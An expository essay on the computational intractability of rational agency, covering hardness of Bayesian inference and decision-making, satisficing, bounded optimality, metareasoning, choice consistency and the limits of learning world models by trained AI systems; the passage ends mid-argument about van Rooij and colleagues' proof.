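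Dagum and Chavez (1993) had medical software of this kind in mind when they wrote *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*. They explain that the number of runs needed to guarantee a given relative error grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability being estimated. If p is zero, no finite number of runs is enough, and it is NP-hard to tell whether p is zero.

Better sampling doesn't solve the problem in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate a conditional probability to within a fixed additive error below 1/2. Answering "50%" every time gives an error of at most 1/2, so under the same assumption, no fast method can guarantee a smaller error in the worst case than this constant guess. Kwisthout notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*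 that their proof holds even with one piece of evidence and at most three parents per node.

We could use such a method to solve satisfiability. We take the network that encodes a formula, set the evidence to be that the formula is true, and estimate the probability that the first variable is true. Because the error is less than 50 percentage points, an estimate above 50% means the real probability is above 0, so some solution makes the variable true. An estimate of 50% or lower means the real probability is below 100%, so some solution makes the variable false. We fix the variable accordingly, simplify the formula, and repeat with the next variable. After doing this for all n variables, we have a solution if there is one.

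For "(x or y) and (not x or z)", two of the four solutions make x true, so the real probability that x is true is 50%. If a sloppy estimate puts it at 80%, we set x to true. The formula then requires z to be true, so the real probability for z is 100%, and any estimate with an error below 50 points will exceed 50%. The evidence makes these questions hard because it restricts the probabilities to the formula's solutions, and the estimator must still work out what those solutions are like.

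Sampling from a conditional distribution without computing any probabilities is also hard in general. An agent that could quickly sample from every conditional distribution could estimate the conditional probabilities by counting samples, which would again solve satisfiability. Huggins notes, however, that some distributions are easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to compute.

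The networks that are hard to approximate contain extreme probabilities, like the 0s and 1s in a truth table. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) states the hardness result for networks whose conditional probabilities may be arbitrarily close to 0.

### Choosing an action without the exact probabilities

An agent ultimately needs to choose an action, and rough probabilities are often enough for that. In the preprint *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (August 2026), Liu investigates whether this makes the task tractable. The states, actions, payoffs and prior probabilities are fixed, and there may be as few as two states and two actions. The agent receives a signal and knows exactly how the process that generated it works. Only this process varies, and the size of an instance is the length of the process's description plus the length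 of the signal.

Suppose a prize is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 1, and opening the other gives 0.5. A machine takes the prize's location as an input and either beeps or stays silent, and the agent has the machine's full wiring diagram.

Liu's first theorem is about always choosing the best action. If P ≠ PP, a polynomial-time method exists only when one action is best in every state, so that the agent can ignore the signal. The two doors don't meet this condition. To see the difficulty, suppose the machine draws random settings for the variables of a formula. If they satisfy the formula, it beeps with probability 3/4 when the prize is on the left and 1/4 when it is on the right. If they don't, these probabilities are reversed. When a share z of all settings satisfy the formula, the probability of "left" after a beep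 is 1/4 + z/2. Left is therefore the better door exactly when more than half of all settings satisfy the formula, and deciding that is PP-complete. (Liu's construction also avoids exact ties.)

But if z is within a billionth of 1/2, opening the wrong door in this example loses less than a billionth of a point on average. So Liu next requires only a guaranteed percentage of the best expected payoff after every signal. Always opening the left door guarantees 50%, because even when the prize is certainly on the right, the agent gets 0.5 instead of 1. Liu proves that if P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed percentage above 50%. In general, the limit is the highest percentage the agent could guarantee by always taking the same action, whatever the signal.

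The proof is simple when there are two doors. It starts with two formulas, L and R, over the same variables. The machine draws random values for the variables and beeps if they satisfy L (when the prize is on the left) or R (when it is on the right). If the method opens the left door after a beep, R can't be the only formula with a solution. If it were, a beep would prove that the prize was on the right, and the method would get only 50% of the best payoff, which is less than it guarantees. We can therefore discard R, knowing that if either formula has a solution, L has one. If the method opens the right door, we discard L instead.

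To solve a formula, let L be the formula with its first variable set to true, and R the formula with that variable set to false. Running the method shows which half to discard. We repeat this for each remaining variable until one complete setting is left. That setting satisfies the formula if any setting does.

Flipping a coin does better. It opens the correct door half the time, so its expected payoff is at least 75% of the best possible after every signal. Liu shows that beating the best such gamble is still intractable, assuming RP ≠ NP. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomized method can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes".

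Requiring a guarantee after every signal is very strict. With a hundred variables and a single solution, the machine in the last proof beeps at most once in about 10^30 runs, so an agent that maximizes expected payoff has little reason to care what happens after a beep. Liu also considers average performance over all signals. Always opening the left door earns 0.75 on average, and no method can average more than 1, so an agent can get at least 75% of the best average without looking at the signal. Liu proves that guaranteeing any higher percentage is intractable if BPP ≠ SZK, even if the method can use random bits and fail with some fixed probability. BPP contains the problems that fast randomized methods can solve with a small chance of error. SZK includes the problem of telling whether two sampling programs have very similar or very different outputs. The assumption that BPP ≠ SZK is stronger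 than P ≠ NP, but several cryptosystems depend on it.

In this proof, the machine prints the output of one program if the prize is on the left and of another if it is on the right. If the outputs are very different, an ideal agent can nearly always tell where the prize is, so its average payoff is close to 1, and a method that guarantees 80% of the best possible average gets close to 0.8 or more. If the outputs are almost the same, no agent can average much more than 0.75. Simulating the game and averaging the method's payoffs would therefore show whether the two programs' outputs are very different or almost the same.

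The difficulty disappears if there are few possible signals and the method may fail occasionally. The agent can simulate the machine many times with the prize behind each door, count how often each signal appears, and choose the door that would have done best. With two signals, by Liu's formula, fewer than 5,000 runs per door are enough for 95% of the best average payoff with 99% confidence. A hundred signals take about 53,000 runs per door, and a billion take about 500 billion. Liu also shows that for this kind of task, no method that learns about the machine only through advance simulation can do much better.

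| What the method must guarantee | When a fast method exists | Assumption behind the hardness | With the two doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best action after every signal | One action is best in every state | P ≠ PP | Never |
| A percentage of the best payoff after every signal, without random choices | A fixed action already achieves it | P ≠ NP | Up to 50% |
| A percentage of the best average payoff | A fixed action already achieves it | BPP ≠ SZK | Up to 75% |
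| The same, with few possible signals and a small chance of failure | Always, for any percentage below 100% | None needed | Anything below 100% |

The percentages depend on where the payoff scale starts, so they shouldn't be taken too seriously. If the doors paid 101 and 100.5, ignoring the signal would guarantee over 99% of the best payoff. Liu's theorems would still apply, because they show that the agent can't be sure of doing better than it would by ignoring the signal.

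The result about averages is probably the most relevant to real agents, which can usually tolerate doing badly after very rare signals. It applies only when the number of possible signals is enormous, but any camera can produce that many different images. Liu adds that these are worst-case results and that particular machines may be easy to interpret.

### Aspiration levels

Simon's satisficer takes the first option that meets its aspiration level, so it doesn't need to know how good the best option is. This saves a great deal of work when acceptable options are common. If one policy in a thousand is acceptable, an agent that picks policies at random will need about a thousand tries on average, however many policies there are, and the search will be short if it can evaluate each policy quickly.

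In the worst case, though, a fixed aspiration level doesn't make the problem easier, because the threshold K in the hardness proofs is an aspiration level. A satisficer that always finds a policy worth at least K when one exists, and otherwise reports that none does, solves the problem those proofs show to be hard.

Finding a good-enough answer can be as hard as finding a better one. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a 2011 letter by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, cites Shimony's proof that it is NP-hard to find an explanation with a probability of at least q given the evidence, for any q between 0 and 1, so lowering the threshold from 99% to 1% doesn't make the problem tractable.

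Lusena and colleagues have a similar result for policies that choose each action from the latest observation alone. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always find one that does at least as well as the average such policy. In their construction, the process goes through the clauses of a formula and shows the agent only the variable it must set, so the agent has to give that variable the same value every time. A policy earns 1 if its values satisfy every clause, and 0 otherwise. If the formula has a solution, the average reward is slightly above 0, and only a policy that solves the formula can match it.

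Some aspirations are easy to check. If rewards are never negative and the policy can keep track of time, some policy is worth more than 0 exactly when the agent has some chance of reaching a positive reward. A computer can quickly determine whether the agent has that chance.

In Simon's own model, the aspiration level falls when the search fails and rises when good options are easy to find. An agent like this can always finish on time. It might examine 1,000 options, halve its aspiration if none of them is good enough, and continue until something qualifies. But it gives up any guarantee about how the option it accepts compares with the best one available. Suppose a safe with a ten-digit code holds 100 points, and walking away is worth 1 point. An agent that starts with an aspiration of 100 tries 7,000 of the 10 billion codes, halves its aspiration seven times, and accepts the 1 point for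 walking away, which is 1% of the value of the best option.

A better rule for lowering the aspiration can't fix this in general. A fast rule that always found a policy within a constant factor of the best would be an approximation method of the kind that Lusena and colleagues ruled out unless P = NP.

### The argument about human minds

Kwisthout and colleagues argue in their letter that approximating Bayesian inference is generally intractable, as exact inference is. Even finding an explanation close to the most probable one is NP-hard. They were writing to cognitive scientists who model perception, language and reasoning as Bayesian inference, and who often answered the objection that exact inference is intractable by saying that the brain approximates it.

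Kwisthout and colleagues accept that modellers' approximate algorithms run quickly and give good answers, and they don't deny that minds approximate. They argue that these algorithms succeed because they are used on a restricted set of inputs, so the theory should include the restriction. Once a modeller finds a restriction that makes the problem tractable, exact inference may also be feasible.

van Rooij, Wright and Wareham took the argument further in 2012. If a theory claims that people compute some intractable function, they argue, it is no explanation to add that people do so with a heuristic. A fast heuristic must give the wrong output for some inputs (assuming P ≠ NP), so a person who uses it is computing a different function. They propose changing the theory's account of what people compute.

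This seems right as a point about explanation, but it doesn't show that people reason badly. A heuristic's errors could all fall on inputs that nobody ever meets. Whether people come close to the optimum is an empirical question. Yadav, Hsu and colleagues, in *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems*, argue that computational complexity gives reason to scrutinize the common claim that they do. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, goes further and thinks it is a mistake to say that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality, on any reasonable understanding of "approximate".

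## Can an agent cheaply pick the best method it can afford, or keep its beliefs and choices consistent?

An agent that can't find the best plan, or guarantee one close to it, might still meet a weaker standard. It could run the best program its hardware allows, or it could keep its beliefs free of contradictions and its choices consistent with one set of preferences. Some agent can always meet each of these standards, but doing so may take as much computation as solving the original planning problems.

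### The best program for a given machine

A chess program that searches every line to the end would pick the right move, but it runs out of time and loses. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore propose judging whole programs instead of single moves. The value of a program on a machine M is its expected utility over a set of environments with known probabilities, including the effects of whatever happens while the program is still computing. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if none of the finitely many programs that M can run has a higher value than the agent's own.

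A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a machine can hold only finitely many programs and one of their scores must be the highest. A computer with 8 MB of memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them plays tournament chess at least as well as all the others, but we can't tell which one from this argument.

Finding an agent's bounded-optimal program, the best one its computer can run, is itself an optimization problem and is hard in general. For example, a warehouse robot with a broken camera can't observe anything, so it needs only a fixed list of actions. If its computer can store and play back any such list, its bounded-optimal program plays back the best one. Finding the best list is NP-hard for POMDPs without observations, so finding the program is NP-hard too.

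For some simple agents, though, finding the best method takes little computation. Russell and Subramanian consider a mail-sorting machine that has several procedures for reading an address, each with a known running time and accuracy. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on the best answer it has so far. If it knows the arrival time in advance, it should run the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If the arrival time is random, it may do better to run a quick procedure first and then a slower one.

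Forty procedures can form 2^40, or about a trillion, sequences ordered by accuracy. Dynamic programming finds the best one in roughly n²L steps, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time. For procedures that take 1, 2, …, 40 seconds, this is about 1.3 million steps. In a simulation, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single procedure at the most favourable arrival rate for letters. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they handled only very simple agents, and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with a larger choice of programs.

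They also define a looser version. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is a constant k such that, in every sufficiently complex class of environments, its worst-case value on a machine k times faster is at least as high as any other program's on the original machine. This makes it easier to handle unknown deadlines. The agent can run the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. For any deadline of t seconds, the series contains a program designed for at least t but less than 2t seconds, and the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t seconds in total. A machine four times faster therefore finishes them within t seconds.

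But someone still has to find the programs in the series. For an ordinary problem such as satisfiability, asymptotic bounded optimality requires an algorithm whose worst-case running time is within a constant factor k of the fastest possible. Leonid Levin's general 1973 method for search problems whose answers are easy to check runs all programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and checks every output. A program of L bits gets about 1/2^L of the time, so if the fastest program is 100 bits long, k is about 10^30. Russell and Subramanian want a much smaller k.

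### Deciding what to think about

Instead of relying on a fixed program, an agent could decide as it goes which calculations are worth making. Researchers call this metareasoning. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a robot that can dig at one of three sites or stay put, which is worth 1. Finding nothing is worth 0. The robot has five hours for tests:

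| Site | What may be there | Probability | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gold, worth 5 | 1/8 | Two hours, right 14 times in 15 |
| B | Silver, worth 3 | 1/2 | Three hours, always right |
| C | Copper, worth 2 | 1/2 | Two hours, always right |

Without any tests, the robot should dig at B, for an expected value of 1.5. If it tests B first and finds silver, it can already get 3, but it should spend its last two hours testing A. A positive result there would raise the probability of gold to 2/3 and the value of digging at A to 3.33. This possibility raises the average to 3.06. If the robot finds no silver at B, it should test C instead. Half the time it finds copper, and otherwise it stays put, for an average of 1.5. Testing B first is therefore worth (3.06 + 1.5)/2 = 2.28, compared with 2.25 for starting with C and 2.23 for starting with A.

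Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the first test is NP-hard, even when each option has at most one test and can only turn out to be worth 1, 0 or −1. Suppose each site has a tiny chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth −1, while staying put is worth 0. The robot should maximize its chance of finding a good site, which is almost exactly the sum of the chances at the sites it tests. It therefore has to find the set of tests with the highest total chance that fits in its limited time, which is the suitcase problem with hours instead of kilograms. Fast methods get within 1% of the best suitcase, so instances like these pose little difficulty for a robot that accepts a small loss.

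Deciding how best to divide time between several problems can also be NP-complete. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a newspaper company has a few hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by splitting the time between two cities. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending them all on the third city. The problem is easy if each extra hour on a city helps less than the hour before, but many algorithms have a setup phase in which nothing improves.

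Conitzer and Sandholm's strongest result concerns an agent that may ask a limited number of questions and gets a reward only if it ends up certain of the state of the world. When one state can produce several different answers to the same question, choosing the questions is PSPACE-hard. As in the proof for POMDPs, the agent and a series of coin flips set the variables of a formula. The agent sets a variable by choosing a question, and the random answer is the coin flip. Each answer rules out the clauses that those two settings make true, and the agent can be certain only when every clause is gone. So deciding what to find out can be as hard as planning for a POMDP with a fixed horizon. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that optimal metareasoning can't be expected to be feasible in every case, but they don't consider this an argument against metareasoning itself.

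Even when metareasoning is tractable, it may not save any time. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that for one class of MDPs, metareasoning takes time at most polynomial in the planner's running time. But an agent gains nothing if it has to simulate its planner to decide whether to run it. It also has to decide how long to spend on metareasoning, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on forever. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) concludes that metareasoning therefore falls short as a model of bounded rationality. An agent can stop the regress with a fixed rule, such as "think for ten seconds", but nothing guarantees that the rule is the best one.

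### Acquiring good heuristics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that people don't need to optimize, and that the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of fast heuristics suited to its environment. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) reply that the heuristics are tractable to use, but the theory also needs a tractable way for the mind to acquire them.

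Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, define this problem precisely. They represent a heuristic as an ordered list of cues, each paired with an action, plus a default action. One heuristic might be "if the stranger is smiling, trust her; otherwise, if a friend recommended her, trust her; otherwise, keep your distance". A toolbox consists of several such lists and another that selects which one to use. With ten cues and five actions, there are about 2 × 10^17 ways to write a single list that uses every cue once.

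Rich and colleagues prove that finding even an adequate toolbox for a given environment is intractable, whether through natural selection, learning or a mixture of the two. The problem remains intractable even if the toolbox evolved together with its environment. They say that the toolbox theory leaves out a crucial part of the explanation, though they don't claim that it is false.

The natural reply is that the search has to happen only once. If a designer uses a thousand computers for a year to find a program, and a billion devices then run it for a year each, the search adds only a millionth to the total computing time. Evolution could have paid the same one-off cost for us. The result doesn't have to be perfect, either. Russell and Subramanian show that if a learner can find procedures within 0.01 of the best and estimate their quality to within 0.01, the resulting program is, with high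 probability, within 0.03 of bounded-optimal. (This assumes that such procedures are easy to learn.)

The reply is right about the computation needed per decision, but sharing an exponential computation among many users doesn't make it feasible. If evolution had tried 10^40 organisms, it could have tested every combination of only about 133 yes/no design choices. Natural selection is much better than blind testing because it builds on partial successes, but if the problem is intractable, no feasible process is guaranteed to succeed in every environment. Accepting a merely adequate toolbox doesn't by itself help, because Rich and colleagues' theorem already covers such toolboxes.

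However, evolution didn't have to succeed in every environment. Rich and colleagues allow that we may have evolved good toolboxes through extraordinary luck, in which case evolution wouldn't really explain them. A less mysterious possibility is that our environment is one of the easy instances. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, but it means that anyone who relies on evolution or a designer to find good heuristics has to say what makes the actual search easy.

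### Consistent beliefs

Checking even a modest number of beliefs for consistency with a truth table can be infeasible, although consistency seems like a more modest requirement than good planning, since an agent with bad plans can still avoid contradicting itself. In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who proposed a standard of "minimal rationality" for limited agents, gave the example of 138 independent beliefs. Their truth table has 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41. Even a machine that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need about 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe.

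If the beliefs in this example were independent of one another, they couldn't conflict, and there would be nothing to test. The difficulty arises when beliefs combine 138 elementary facts in overlapping ways, as in "either the valve or the pump has failed". A truth table is also an inefficient way to test them. When each belief is a clause about three facts, a randomized method that Uwe Schöning published in 1999 needs on the order of (4/3)^n tries for n facts, or about 10^17 for 138. The number of tries still grows exponentially with n, and testing such beliefs for consistency in general is the satisfiability problem.

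An agent can avoid having to check its beliefs for consistency by storing them as a Bayesian network. The network defines a single joint distribution, so the beliefs it implies can't contradict each other. But calculating those beliefs from the network is at least as hard as checking for consistency.

### Consistent choices

Economists usually call an agent's choices rational if they maximize expected utility for some utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices fit this description if they satisfy a few axioms, such as never preferring A to B and B to C but also C to A. Any utility function is allowed, so the agent doesn't have to want anything sensible. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) studies what such an agent can be like if it must also choose in polynomial time.

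In his model, an agent makes n related decisions with uncertain outcomes, such as which assets to buy. A menu lists the options for each decision. The agent needs a single tractable rule for choosing from every such menu.

A small example shows the source of the difficulty. An investor has to pay a rent of 1 and has no use for extra income. The economy has three equally likely states. She owns one asset that pays 1 in state 1 and another that pays 1 in state 2, and she can add a third asset in one of two versions. The first pays 1 in states 1 and 2, and the second pays 1 only in state 3. On its own, the first version is better because it pays twice as often. But her other assets already cover states 1 and 2, so only the second version guarantees the rent.

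With many assets, this becomes the satisfiability problem. Each clause of a formula corresponds to a state, and each variable corresponds to an asset with a "true" version and a "false" version. Each version pays 1 in the states whose clauses it satisfies. The investor can be certain of paying the rent exactly when the formula has a solution. If she instead valued every unit of income equally, she could choose each asset separately and quickly.

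Camara proves this far beyond the example. If P ≠ NP, and the agent's utility function is continuous and treats all n outcomes alike, as an investor treats income from different assets, then maximizing expected utility is tractable only if the function is a sum of separate terms, one for each outcome. An agent with such a function makes each decision as if the others didn't exist, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. For her problem to be tractable, an investor who cares only about her total income would have to be risk-neutral, so she would never give up expected income for safety.

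When outcomes aren't interchangeable, the agent has more freedom. In Camara's example, a consumer chooses where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. Both purchases depend on the location, but not on each other. She can decide on each purchase separately for every location, then choose the location. With ten locations and twenty products that each come in five varieties, this takes about 1,000 comparisons, while there are about 10^15 combinations. Camara proves that rational and tractable choice must have roughly this form, in which each decision depends on only a few of those still to come. The proof assumes a stronger conjecture, a version of the claim that satisfiability takes exponential time.

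*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 68–78% of the subjects in its experiments as narrow bracketers, who make each decision separately, and 6–13% as considering their decisions together. This fits Camara's prediction, but people may bracket for reasons unrelated to intractability, such as not noticing that two decisions are related. Camara (2023) describes his theory as being about what people can do, which he distinguishes from what they will do.

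### When inconsistency pays

Now suppose the agent has a definite goal, such as paying the rent, instead of whatever utility function makes its choices consistent. Camara proves that for many goals, no tractable rule that satisfies the expected-utility axioms, the economists' standard of rationality, can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, although some tractable rules that violate the axioms can guarantee half or two-thirds of it.

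Suppose the investor has 97 assets. Each can pay 1 either in a shared state with probability 3% or in its own separate state with probability 1%. If she looks at each asset separately and picks the likelier payment, all 97 pay in the same state, and she can pay the rent only 3% of the time. She can raise this to 99%, the best possible, by choosing the shared state for one asset and separate states for the rest. If she flips a coin for each asset, she almost certainly covers the shared state and about half of the others, so she can pay 51.5% of the time. In problems of this kind, coin flips always get her at least half of the best possible chance, because each state she could cover has at least a 1/2 chance of being covered.

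But someone who flips coins makes different choices from the same menu on different days, which an expected-utility maximizer does only when the options are exactly tied. Another version of Camara's work, *high dimensional decision theory*, shows that for many intractable goals, every tractable rule that fits the axioms has an "irrational" alternative that never does worse and sometimes does better. An agent can construct such an alternative by computing both the consistent answer and an approximate one, then taking whichever scores higher.

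### What an observer would see

An observer may not be able to detect these computational limits from an agent's choices. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, study a consumer who buys goods within a budget. Maximizing the consumer's utility is hard in the worst case, but they prove that any record of purchases that fits some utility maximizer also fits one whose utility function is easy to maximize.

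This is possible because a finite record leaves the utility function mostly undetermined. The record shows what the consumer bought at certain prices and which other bundles she could have afforded. Many functions fit that record, and some of them are simple. But a simple function that fits doesn't have to be the consumer's own, and it may mispredict her next purchase.

Camara gets the opposite result because he considers a rule for every possible menu instead of a finite record, and choice under risk instead of ordinary shopping. Liu notes that the hardness also has different sources, since it can come from a complicated utility function in Echenique and colleagues' setting but comes from the huge number of combinations on the menu in Camara's.

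### Must a capable agent look coherent?

Some people expect any sufficiently capable agent to look like a coherent utility maximizer, because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the item it started with but less money. They argue that a capable agent would notice such losses and remove their causes.

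Camara's theorems weaken this argument. Coherence alone takes little computation, because an agent that is indifferent between all options satisfies all the axioms. Being coherent while also pursuing a goal in which many decisions interact takes a lot. The investor who chooses each asset separately is perfectly consistent but pays the rent only 3% of the time, while the one who flips coins is inconsistent but pays it more than half the time. An agent can therefore become less coherent as it gets better at achieving a goal like this. Anyone trying to exploit its inconsistencies would first have to find menus on which it loses, and they have limited computing power too.

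The theorems don't show that capable agents will look incoherent, though, because they apply to rules that must work on every menu of every size, and an agent faces only some menus. It can be fully coherent in small decisions, where it has time to compare every combination, and in large ones that split into nearly separate parts. An observer who saw only those decisions could fit a utility function to them, but it might poorly predict what the agent would do when many decisions interact, which is where a limited agent has the most to gain from breaking the axioms.

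## Does training get round the difficulty?

A modern AI system's decision rule comes from training rather than being written by hand. Engineers build a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and a training process changes those numbers, example by example, until the program does well. Training can take months on thousands of machines, but the finished system answers a question in seconds or minutes because much of the computation was done in advance.

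Computing in advance doesn't make every planning problem easy, since some POMDPs probably have no optimal controller that is both short and fast. But a trained system only has to do well in the world where it is used, not be optimal in every POMDP. Its success depends on whether training can find the rules of that world and on how much the system can compute while running.

### Short rules that nobody can learn

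In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed what is now the standard definition of successful learning. A learner sees random examples, each labelled by an unknown rule. It must produce, in polynomial time, a rule that is probably approximately correct, meaning that with high probability the rule errs on only a small share of new examples.

The number of examples is seldom the obstacle. Suppose the learner considers all 2^1000 rules that 1,000 bits can describe, and picks one that fits every example. A rule that errs more than 1% of the time fits m random examples with a probability of at most 0.99^m. With 70,000 examples this is so small that the chance of any such rule surviving is below 1%, even summed over all 2^1000 rules. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the general formula,

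m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of rules, ε is the error the learner accepts, and δ is the chance of failure it accepts. The number of examples grows only in proportion to the length of a rule's description.

But the learner still has to find a rule that fits, and it can't try 2^1000 of them. Some families of rules have a shortcut. Suppose a machine starts only if certain of its 50 switches are up and certain others are down, while the rest don't matter. There are 3^50 such rules, or about 7 × 10^23. The learner can list all 100 conditions ("switch 1 is up", "switch 1 is down" and so on) and keep only those that held every time the machine started. By the formula, about 6,000 examples are enough for 1% error with 99% confidence.

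A rule can look random and still be easy to learn. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of switches in some secret set are up. Flipping any one of those switches turns the lamp on or off, so very similar settings give different results. But each example gives a linear equation whose unknowns represent which switches are in the set, and a computer can solve such equations quickly.

Cryptographers know how to build rules with no such weakness, provided one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). A pseudorandom function has a short secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can tell its outputs from random bits, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* credits Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali with proving that pseudorandom functions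 can be built from one-way functions.

Imagine a robot in a building with 2^128 rooms. Each room has a 128-bit number on the wall and two doors, one with a prize worth 1 point behind it. A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key takes the room's number and determines which door has the prize. The robot can visit the rooms in any order, and after each choice it finds out which door was right.

A robot with the key would get the prize every time. A few hundred answers almost certainly fit only one key, so the robot soon has enough information to identify it. But checking all the keys at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years, and no feasible method does noticeably better than guessing in new rooms. If one did, we could use it to tell the pseudorandom function from coin flips by training it on some of the answers and testing it on the rest. Real coin flips have nothing to do with earlier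 ones, so the method couldn't beat 50% on them, and a higher score would show that the answers came from the function.

The robot has no planning problem here, because acting well is trivial once it knows the rule. The rule, including its key, fits on a page and runs in a fraction of a second, but no feasible training on the robot's experience will find it.

Michael Kearns and Valiant used this idea to prove limits on learning much simpler-looking things, including finite automata. These automata are like the ones in the proof that planning with no last step is undecidable, but without the randomness. According to *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), they showed that learning automata from examples is at least as hard as breaking the RSA cryptosystem, even if the learner doesn't have to express its predictions as an automaton. The 2021 paper extends the hardness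 to learners that see uniformly random inputs and only have to do slightly better than chance.

Experiments can help a great deal. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can identify an automaton efficiently if it is allowed to test sequences of its choice, propose a model, and get a counterexample whenever the model is wrong. But choosing which rooms to visit doesn't help in the building with the two doors.

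Pseudorandom functions are more than a contrived exception, because hardness of learning and pseudorandomness go together more generally. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves the two equivalent for typical classes of circuits. Roughly, if every efficient learner fails on some function in the class, the class can compute pseudorandom functions.

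So some worlds with short rules are infeasible to learn. Parts of our own world are like this, because people encrypt their messages. A system that sees only well-encrypted traffic won't learn to predict it, however long it trains. But ciphers are hard to learn because people designed them that way, and we can't infer from these theorems how much of the rest of the world resembles a cipher.

### What a general agent has to learn

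*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned how the world works. Such an agent therefore can't avoid the problem by learning only how to act.

Their environment is an MDP without a reward. It has finitely many states, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent at depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

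Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out the environment's transition probabilities from it. If some action leads to some state with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose a lever works half the time, and the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 90% of the best possible. At depth n = 101, its policy reveals the probability that the lever works to within 7.5 percentage points. At n = 10,001, the error is at most 0.75 points. Long goals require so much knowledge that even if the agent's chance is 10% of the best possible at depth 10,001, its policy reveals the probability to within 2.3 points.

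In the proof, we can ask the agent to pull the lever 100 times and let it commit, with its first move, to getting either at most 30 successes or more than 30. A competent agent tends to commit to the likelier outcome. We then vary the cut-off to find the point at which the agent switches, and use that point to estimate how often the lever works.

An agent with only one-step goals doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals may contain no information about them. They also tested agents that broke their assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

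They conclude that training an agent to generalize to a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. Where learning such a model is infeasible, nothing guarantees that the agent will succeed at long tasks it hasn't practised. It will have to keep learning as it acts, and how fast it can interact with the world limits how fast it learns.

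The theorem is about information, so by itself it doesn't show that learning a world model takes too much computation. With 20 states, the agent can count how often each transition happens. The limit matters when there are too many states to visit and no shortcut for predicting the unvisited ones, as in the building with the two doors. Competence is also a demanding standard. It requires the agent to come within a fixed factor of the best possible result on every goal, and a system can be very useful without doing that.

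An accurate world model isn't enough either. Richens and colleagues note that one can derive good policies for any well-defined objective from such a model without further interaction. The model does contain the information needed, but deriving the policy is the planning problem, which is EXPTIME-complete for MDPs with compact descriptions.

### Is a human-like system too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger claim. They say they have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable.

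"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution of situations and human responses to them. She has to find a program, no larger than some limit K, that responds as a human might. The standard is very low. Her method may usually fail, and the program only has to beat random choice by a non-negligible margin, meaning one that shrinks no faster than one over some polynomial in the size of the situations.

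The proof is a reduction from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. Given samples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of two cases holds, one must say which it is:

1. Some fast program of size at most k answers every question correctly.
2. No program of size at most k does more than negligibly better than a coin flip.

If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could give it the samples, treating the questions as situations and the answers as human behaviour, and then test the resulting program on fresh samples. In the first case a good program exists, so after enough attempts the method would find one that beats chance. In the second case no program beats chance. We could therefore tell from the test which case holds, which would give us a fast randomized method for an NP-hard problem.

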